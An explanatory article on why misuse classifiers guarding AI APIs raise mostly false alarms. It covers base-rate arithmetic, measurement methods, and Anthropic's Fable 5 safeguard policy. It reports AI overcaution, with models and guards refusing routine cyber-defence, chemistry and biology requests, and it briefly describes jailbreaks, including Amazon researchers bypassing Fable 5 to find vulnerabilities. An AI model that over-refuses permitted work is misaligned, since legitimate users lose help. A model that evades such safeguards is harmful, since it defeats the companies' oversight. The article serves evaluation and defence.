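# Reducing false positives from misuse classifiers on AI API traffic

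## What a misuse classifier does and why most of its alarms are false

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to large language models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request, usually text, and receives the model's answer. Almost all of this traffic is ordinary work, but a very small part comes from people who want help with something the company prohibits, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. To catch these requests, the companies run misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that score a request, an answer or both for how likely they are to involve prohibited use. When a score is high enough, the classifier raises a flag, and the platform blocks the answer, passes the request to a less capable model, or keeps a record for someone to review.

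Classifiers miss some misuse and flag some innocent requests. A flag on an innocent request is called a false positive, or false alarm. Because misuse is so rare, most of the requests a classifier flags will be innocent, even if it correctly clears 99.9% of innocent requests.

### Where classifiers sit on a platform

An input classifier can read the request alone, before the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic trained to guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and after each token the output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the platform cuts the answer off and cannot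 reverse that decision, so a single high estimate anywhere in a long answer to an innocent question is enough for a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the pair with one classifier that reads the growing answer alongside the request, because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

The platform can also search its records after an answer has gone out. This is too late to stop the answer, but it reveals patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model Claude Fable 5, lists this kind of retroactive analysis alongside live classifiers and the model's own training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes much the same layers: refusals by the model, monitors in the surrounding system, and offline detection.

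The model's own refusals are easy to confuse with classifier flags because both leave the user without an answer. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal is part of what the model writes, and the model can explain it or help with the harmless part of the request. A classifier is a separate system with a threshold for flagging requests. The company can change that threshold overnight without retraining the model, whereas the model's refusals have no such setting.

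A programmer can tell from the API's response whether a classifier intervened or the model itself refused. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, a classifier's intervention arrives as a technically successful response whose "stop reason" field holds the word "refusal", along with the policy category, for example "cyber". A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, and input that fails validation returns an error code. Software that checks only for errors will therefore miss the classifier's flags, and software that counts only stop reasons will miss the model's refusals. Anyone trying to reduce false alarms has to distinguish the two because their remedies differ.

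Researchers therefore test the model and its classifiers separately. OpenAI tests how GPT-6 Astra handles difficult prompts with the system-level safeguards switched off, to see the model's underlying behaviour. Sharma and colleagues measured what classifiers add, using a sample of prompts from a programme in which they had paid outsiders to try to break the safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful detail in response to about 16% of these prompts, and safety training reduced that only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had heavily reworded their questions to get past the safeguards. The classifiers did most of the blocking against people who were trying hard, which is a good part of the case for tolerating their false alarms.

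### The terms, and one day's traffic

A classifier gives each request a score, and the platform acts when that score is above a set threshold. The other terms depend on whether a request really was misuse and whether the classifier flagged it.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier flags 90% of the misuse and 0.1% of everything else. One day then looks like this:

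| | Misuse | Benign | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 10,000 (false positives) | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,989,900 (true negatives) | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column. Recall is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, here 10,000 out of 9,999,900, or 0.1%. Precision is calculated from the top row and is the share of flags that are misuse, here 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 1 in 100,000, and the flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags.

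So more than 99 in 100 flags are false, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one benign request in a thousand. The most common mistake on this subject is to confuse the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a benign request is flagged, with precision, which is the chance that a flagged request is misuse.

Written out, with $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

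$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

For half of all flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. Since $1-b$ is almost 1, the false-positive rate must fall to about the base rate times the recall, which is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.0009%. This would reduce false alarms from 10,000 a day to 90, a factor of about 110.

Better recall hardly improves precision. A classifier that caught all 100 cases at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.99% instead of 0.89%. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which here is 900. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 111. A second flag of the same strength, from a classifier whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would bring the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of misuse.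 If the same innocent phrase triggers both classifiers, however, their flags count as only one piece of evidence.

The example's figure of 0.1% is close to practice. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Their final system ran for a month on the production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of it. At that rate, the imaginary platform would have 5,000 flags a day. Even if these included all 100 cases of misuse, only 2% of the flags would be correct.

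The 100 cases a day is the least certain number in this example. Nobody can count the misuse that every detector missed, so any base rate is partly a guess, and precision depends heavily on it. With the same classifier, precision would be about 8% if 1 request in 10,000 were misuse, 47% at 1 in 1,000, and 90% at 1 in 100. On a test set that is half misuse and half benign, it would be 99.9%. Test sets are often balanced like this, so a classifier's reported precision can be excellent but have little bearing on live traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety API, warns of this problem with its own balanced sets and recomputes precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. Even 1% is a thousand times the base rate in the example above.

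The same problem arises whenever software searches a very large dataset for something rare. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats a calculation about programs that search the web for text in a little-used language. A program with 99% precision and 99% recall on balanced data might find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents that exist in that language. But if it searched 100 billion documents with a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, it would also return 10 million wrong ones.

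### Where the argument comes from

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test for it means. In the paper's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

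Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and faces two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are suspicious. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. If the system detected only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognises attacks. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

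The same arithmetic applies to AI traffic, but the consequences are somewhat different. Axelsson worried that a single security officer who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop looking. Axelsson assumed that the tolerable limit was 50% false alarms, but found no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm sooner than that. A classifier that blocks answers automatically doesn't rely on an officer's attention, so it can run at 1% precision indefinitely, and the burden falls on the 10,000 users. Whether 1% is tolerable then depends on what a flag does. If it interrupts one answer, a company may reasonably care more about the false-positive rate, which measures how often an ordinary customer runs into trouble. If it leads to a closed account or a report to the authorities, precision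 matters more, and 1% is terrible.

Axelsson also raised the problem of what to count as one event, which is harder for AI platforms than it was for networks. The table above counts requests, but a person planning an attack seldom sends just one, and the unit could just as well be a conversation, a day's activity or an account. Each choice gives a different base rate and a different false-positive rate for the same classifier.

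### Three things people call a false positive

The table has a column for benign requests, but it isn't always clear which requests belong in it. The term "false positive" covers at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of false positive is an error in which the classifier flags a request the company never meant to block. For example, a programmer pastes in a script that keeps crashing and asks why, and the classifier labels the script as attack code. Anthropic acknowledged a problem of this kind in June 2026, when a retrained cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 began to flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Better training data or a better classifier can, in principle, remove such errors.

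The company also blocks some requests on purpose although it thinks they are probably harmless, such as a question about what a blood test result means. Anthropic calls this probably benign but blocked content a safety margin. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that would now be blocked far less often. A flag on the blood test question is a false positive by the definition in the table, but the classifier did what it was built to do. More training on the same rules would only make it do so more reliably, so the remedy is to change the rules.

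The hardest cases are dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Biology has many of them. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Dual-use requests also arise in computer security. The administrator of a small web shop might ask the model to search the shop's code for security holes, and a thief with a stolen copy of the code could send an identical request. If a classifier flags the administrator's request, the administrator will call it a false alarm. Anthropic will consider the flag correct, because it counts searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers should block. Both understand the request but disagree about how to label it. Knowing what the person intends to do next would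 settle the disagreement, but the text alone may not show that.

The way dual-use requests are labelled has a large effect on precision. Suppose that 5,000 of the imaginary platform's daily requests, until now counted as benign, are dual-use, and that the classifier flags 4,500 of them. It now raises about 14,600 flags a day. If dual-use requests count as benign, 90 of the flags are right and precision is 0.6%. If they count as prohibited, 4,590 are right and precision is 31%. Only the labels differ between the two cases, so a precision figure is close to meaningless without a statement of who labelled the dual-use requests and by what rule.

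### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Raising the threshold, so that only higher scores trigger a flag, would reduce the 10,000 false alarms. But as Axelsson described, a higher threshold lowers the detection rate along with the false-alarm rate. Some misuse scores lower than some innocent requests, so no threshold can separate them completely.

A toy model shows the size of the price. Let the scores of benign requests follow a bell curve, let those of misuse follow another of the same width, and set the distance between the two so that the classifier has 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, as before. Moving only the threshold then gives:

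| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Misuse caught, of 100 | Misuse missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 98 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 74 | 26 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 54 | 46 | 35% |
| 0.0005% | 48 | 48 | 52 | 50% |

To make half its flags correct this way, the platform has to let through more than half of the misuse. (The false-positive rate in the last row is lower than the 0.0009% worked out earlier because recall has fallen too. With fewer true alarms, there must also be fewer false ones for half the flags to be correct.) The true trade-off is probably worse, because real scores have no reason to follow such tidy curves and people trying to evade a classifier will push their own scores down. Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on the harm. It may well be for spam, but few people would accept 42 more misses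 a day on help with a biological weapon to spare users some interruptions.

The first version of the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested was at the opposite extreme. It put robustness ahead of everything else and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version used the same rules about weapons, but with more written examples of permitted content, more varied training data and recalibrated thresholds. Its false-positive rate was about 1.74%, and fewer attacks got through. People had devised the attacks in that comparison against the older version, so the comparison favors the newer one. Even so, the result is encouraging, because both kinds of mistake seem to have fallen, and changing the threshold alone can only reduce one by increasing the other.

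Besides moving the threshold, a platform has five main ways to reduce false alarms or the harm they do. It can change the policy so that the classifier no longer flags requests the company would be happy to answer. It can calibrate the threshold on live traffic, so that a setting meant to flag 0.1% of benign requests doesn't flag several times that many. It can combine evidence within a single exchange, for instance in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. It can pool scores across similar requests, so that one odd result counts for less and a repeated pattern counts for more. Finally, it can make the response to a flag milder, which doesn't reduce the number of false alarms but makes each one less disruptive for the user.

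## How false alarms are counted and who bears them

Filling in the table for the imaginary platform requires knowing which of the 10 million requests were benign. On a real platform, nobody knows this. People can label perhaps a few thousand requests a day and a model can label many more, but both make mistakes, and two careful reviewers may disagree about a dual-use request. The true false-positive rate of live traffic is therefore unknown, so companies and researchers rely on stand-ins: the flag rate, reviewed samples, public chat logs, sets of hard benign prompts, and appeals. Published figures range from zero to well over half, in good part because the test material differs.

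### The flag rate as an upper limit

The flag rate is the easiest figure to get, because the platform only has to count its flags. With $b$, $r$ and $f$ standing for base rate, recall and false-positive rate as before, and $\varphi$ for the flag rate,

$$\varphi = b\,r + (1-b)\,f = f + b\,(r-f).$$

The last term is positive whenever the classifier flags misuse more often than benign use ($r > f$). The false-positive rate then can't be higher than the flag rate. The two rates differ by at most the base rate, so they are nearly equal when misuse is very rare. On the imaginary platform, the flag rate is 0.1009% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

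The condition could fail if everyone misusing the platform had learned to keep their scores very low. But even if the classifier caught no misuse, the flag rate would understate the false-positive rate by only one part in 100,000.

Dual-use requests are a bigger problem for the bound. In the earlier example with 5,000 of them, the classifier flags about 0.146% of traffic. The false-positive rate is 0.1%, well below the flag rate, if dual-use requests count as prohibited, and about 0.145% if they count as benign. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how many flags were mistakes.

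The flag rate is also nearly useless for noticing missed misuse. Only 90 of the platform's 10,090 daily flags are correct, so if the classifier stopped catching misuse altogether, the rate would fall by less than 1%, which is easy to mistake for normal daily variation.

### Reviewing a sample

A platform can estimate precision by having people or a model read a random sample of the flagged requests. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags that were wrong then gives a close estimate of the false-positive rate.

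Reviewers' mistakes can distort estimated precision much more than the estimated false-positive rate. Suppose reviewers read all 10,090 flags, recognise the 90 real cases, and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. They will report about 190 cases of misuse, so precision will appear to be 1.9% when it is really 0.9%. The estimated false-positive rate will barely change, from 0.1% to 0.099%. A reviewing model that misreads the same words as the classifier would make these errors larger, because it would confirm more of the false alarms.

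Requests the classifier didn't flag are much harder to sample. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a reviewer would have to read an average of 100,000 random requests to find one case of misuse. Social media companies have a similar problem, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with it. Each day the system draws a sample in which widely viewed and risky-looking items have a higher chance of selection. A language model labels the sample according to the written policy. The system then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling. The risk score is used only to choose the sample, not to label it, and even an item with a low score has some chance of selection.

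The labelling model is also a classifier, so the formula for the flag rate applies to it. If the true share of violations is $\theta$, the measured share is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$, where $r$ and $f$ now describe the labeller. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. Once $f$ exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured share, they apply a standard correction, subtracting $f$ from the measured share and dividing the result by $r-f$.

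AI misuse may be too rare for the correction to work. At the imaginary platform's base rate of 0.001%, the same labeller would report about 100 times as much misuse as there was. To correct this, the platform would have to know the labeller's false-positive rate almost perfectly, since an error of just 0.01 percentage points is ten times the actual misuse rate. A more careful labeller would help, but some of the errors come from the policy itself. When Pinterest's experts checked the labeller's false positives, they typically found borderline material and rarely anything plainly benign.

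### Public logs and test sets

Researchers outside the companies can't sample live traffic, so they use public data. The most common stand-in for ordinary use is WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their chats.

These conversations are real but old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates their collection to between April 2023 and May 1, 2024, when the service ran mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A later release of 4.8 million conversations runs into 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later months and discarded everything from September 2024 on, to avoid activity that didn't look like conversation. Both collections also come from a chat window, whereas much API traffic comes from software. This mismatch shows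 up in the flag rates, as two systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to flag 0.1% of WildChat flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

Another approach is to use test sets that contain only benign material, so that every flag is a false positive. The measured rate then depends heavily on how easily the material could be mistaken for misuse. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a guardrail on two models' answers to maths problems, programming exercises, science questions and general instructions. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of one model's answers and 0.01% of the other's. The report calls these rates "apparent" and says they may be slightly too high, because nobody had fully checked the datasets for unsafe content. The larger worry is surely that such questions are too easy, since few people would expect a classifier to mistake a maths problem for a weapons request.

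At the other extreme, researchers write test sets to provoke mistakes. XSTest contains benign prompts with harmful-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model flagged 4.8% of these prompts. OR-Bench is a larger collection of prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used OR-Bench to measure over-blocking. It counted a false refusal whenever a benign prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. With an 8-billion-parameter guard model in place, 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered (95% confidence interval 30% to 40%). On a separate set of 100 benign prompts, the figure was 26% (18% to 35%). The model refused 8 of those 100 prompts without any safeguards, so the guard was responsible for about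 18 of the 26 refusals. Stacking safeguards increased false refusals. Six other safeguards, without the guard model, refused 56 of the 100 prompts between them.

A platform using such a guard would not necessarily block a quarter of its customers' requests, because ordinary traffic contains few prompts like these. Hard sets are useful for comparing guards and finding what confuses them, but the comparisons depend on the set. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Google's guard model ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain words typical of attempts to hijack a model. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models on a different benchmark, ranked the ShieldGemma models among the worst for over-blocking, with far more false positives than misses.

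False-positive rates can also be low because of how researchers build the test set. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an experiment in which image guards had false-positive rates of 0.0% to 0.4% on clean images. The experimenters had first filtered the images with the guard under test and regenerated any prompt that caused a false positive. This was reasonable for studying deliberate tampering with images, but the rates give almost no information about how often the guard blocks innocent users.

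A classifier can also avoid false alarms by catching very little. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised products and several general models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. LLM Guard had no false positives but caught only 0.2% of disguised attacks. GPT-4 caught about 87% of them, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The study couldn't test the classifiers that the large AI companies run on their own platforms, because outsiders have no access to them, and nearly all the evidence about those classifiers comes from the companies.

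### Shadow deployment

The best evidence a company can gather comes from shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but the platform doesn't act on the scores. The company can then see which answers the classifier would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate of their final system this way in December 2025. Shadow deployment solves the main problem with WildChat because the requests come from the platform's own customers in their actual proportions.

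Shadow mode can expose a systematic mistake before it affects anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from a system of AI agents in daily use, where a monitor checked for fabricated content. That task differs from catching misuse but carries the same risk of false alarms. On the first day in shadow mode, a rule meant to catch suspiciously repetitive text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The mistake would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the rule that same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms in 26 days.

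Those quiet days are good evidence about false alarms but almost no evidence about recall, because a monitor that never fires would produce the same result. The developers tested recall only offline, where the monitor caught all six problems it was supposed to catch.

Figures from a shadow deployment may also differ from those after the platform starts blocking. A user whose question is blocked may rephrase it and try again, and an automated agent may resend the same request many times, so one false alarm can turn into several. Other users will give up and leave. None of this happens in a shadow deployment, because users don't see the flags. People trying to misuse the platform don't react either, so recall looks better than it will be once blocking starts.

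### Requests, sessions and accounts

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it is a rate per request. Someone using a coding agent may send 100 requests in one sitting. If the classifier flags each request independently with probability $f$, the chance of at least one flag in a session of $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ = 0.05% and $n$ = 100, this is about 4.9%, or one session in twenty. This is probably the number that matters for a long-running agent that stops at the first blocked request. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measures usability similarly, using a "session completion rate", which is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

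Flags are unlikely to be independent, though. A programmer who works on one file all afternoon keeps sending the same code, and chat software often resends the whole conversation with every new message, so a phrase that triggers the classifier once will probably do so again. The average number of flags per session doesn't change when flags cluster, but they fall in fewer sessions. To find the share of sessions affected, divide the average number of flags per session by the average number in the sessions that have any. For a flag rate of 0.05%, this gives:

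| Requests per session | Sessions affected if flags are independent | Sessions affected if each has ten flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |

So the same classifier, on the same traffic, might interrupt one 100-request session in twenty or one in two hundred, depending on how much its false alarms cluster. A company can easily count the interrupted sessions, and a flag rate per request means little to a customer without that count. Clustering interrupts fewer sessions, but those in the last column are each flagged ten times and may be impossible to finish.

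The largest unit is the account, where the public evidence comes from appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 11% of appeals succeeded, so proven mistakes amount to 0.4% of all bans. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure would be 11%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate may well lie between the two, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the higher estimate is almost 30 times the lower one.

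Both figures are also shares of bans, so they are evidence about precision but not about the false-positive rate. They don't measure classifiers alone, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that about 4% of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2024. The rise to 11% could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them. A user who has one answer blocked by a classifier but isn't banned doesn't appear in these numbers.

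### Who gets the false alarms

Each figure so far is an average over everyone in the sample, but some groups get false alarms more often than others. Suppose computer security workers send 1% of the imaginary platform's requests but receive half of its 10,000 daily false alarms. Their false-positive rate is 5% and everyone else's is about 0.05%, but the platform still reports 0.1%.

Real classifiers show differences of this size. Sharma and colleagues tested a pair of chemical-weapons classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times as much. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by specialists. A chemist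 with difficult questions would be flagged far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that the classifiers weren't capable enough at chemistry.

The most detailed study of a single group concerns people who defend computer networks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from Scale AI's research group Scale Labs, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. They refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied enormously by task:

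| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words from a short list of attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of others. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) notes that, as a partial exception, models seemed somewhat more willing to help with damage already under way.

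The refusal rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a check of 200 answers, this method found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because requests with attack words tend to concern different tasks from requests without them. And the researchers treated every request as legitimate because of where it came from. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which a reasonable person who didn't know about the competition might also have refused.

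More importantly, the study measured refusals by the models themselves, so the 12.2% and 43.8% figures can't be carried over to a separate classifier. The difficulty of dual-use requests does carry over, since a classifier that reads only the text has no more information than the model did.

There is some direct evidence that guard models are also sensitive to vocabulary, some much more than others. On NotInject, *Safety Reconstructed* found that the false-positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%, and two other guards stayed at zero throughout. A similar problem affects people who talk about prejudice. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested guard models on hate speech detection, which they were not built for. One flagged about 65% of replies arguing against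 hate and 52% of cases in which people reclaimed a slur for their own group.

Single words don't fully explain refusals, however. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, attack words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning did much better. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. If classifier flags follow the same pattern, a defender who gets one false alarm should expect more that day, because the next request will probably resemble the last.

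## Deciding what the classifier should block

Many false alarms, like the one on the blood test question, come from the written policy, and only revising the policy can remove them. Anthropic revised its rules several times for Claude Fable 5 and its successors between June and November 2026, and described much of the process publicly.

### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic uses the term "constitution" for the written rules that define which content a classifier should block and which it should allow. Developers use these rules to produce training examples of both kinds, and the classifier applies what it learns from them to requests that nobody anticipated. An overly broad rule therefore affects many training examples. If the rules block all of biology, the examples of blocked content will include school homework, and the classifier will learn to block it.

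A more detailed constitution can reduce false alarms. Its writers can describe harmless topics close to a dangerous one and generate examples of them to train the classifier to tell the difference. Sharma and colleagues' later classifier raised far fewer false alarms than their first, and it was also trained on more examples of permitted content.

The safety margin is the probably benign content that a company blocks on purpose. If all requests were arranged along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, the policy's boundary would fall somewhere on the line, and the classifier would start blocking a little before it. The margin is the distance between those two points. It catches harmful requests that look slightly milder than they are, but it also blocks harmless requests that look slightly worse than they are.

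A company can reduce false alarms by prohibiting less, by narrowing the margin around what it prohibits, or by training the classifier to distinguish prohibited requests from allowed ones more accurately. Only the third method reduces false alarms without letting through anything the company previously wanted to stop. Companies tend to announce a single figure for the combined effect, so readers can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive rule.

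The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier will often reach only content that is probably harmless.

### The launch in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They use the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

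Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this without any specific training. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being, and openly accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release earlier.

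Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in fifty concerned biology, the classifiers could interrupt every biology session and add only two percentage points to this average. Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions, so we can't compare it directly with the 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment.

Complaints began almost immediately. The day after the launch, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question went to the weaker model, according to the newsletter's article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. *Claude Fable 5*, an article on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.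 Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told the trade magazine CSO that the system had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

SecurityBrief US quoted another security practitioner, whose team had seen far more interruptions than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" the practitioner attributed to Anthropic. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, often triggered the fallback. Anthropic's figure was actually the share of all users' sessions with any fallback, justified or not, so it doesn't conflict with a much higher rate for one security team.

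These anecdotes come from people who were annoyed enough to complain, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem was, but we can learn something from them about its nature. "What is protein?" is plainly not a borderline question, but flagging it was correct under a policy of blocking nearly all biology. The security complaints are harder to explain by policy alone. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be recognising cybersecurity as a subject, with little attempt to separate benign from malicious work. The model itself seems to have contributed less to the problem, at least outside these areas. Anthropic's system card for the launch reported very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its general usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

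### The July redeployment

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

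Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop this behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more benign requests during coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, programmers got more false alarms in order to prevent something that much weaker models could already do. The new classifier may have helped to end the export controls, which would benefit users considerably, but that is separate from preventing cyberattacks.

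The episode also shows a disadvantage of wide margins. The more harmless work a company blocks, the more ways there are to "bypass" its safeguards without doing anything dangerous. An outsider who sees a blocked task succeed can't easily tell whether the task was dangerous or was only blocked as part of the margin. Anthropic responded by proposing a severity scale for jailbreaks and explaining in more detail what it meant to block.

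### Four categories of cybersecurity requests

In the explanation that followed the redeployment, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
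| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

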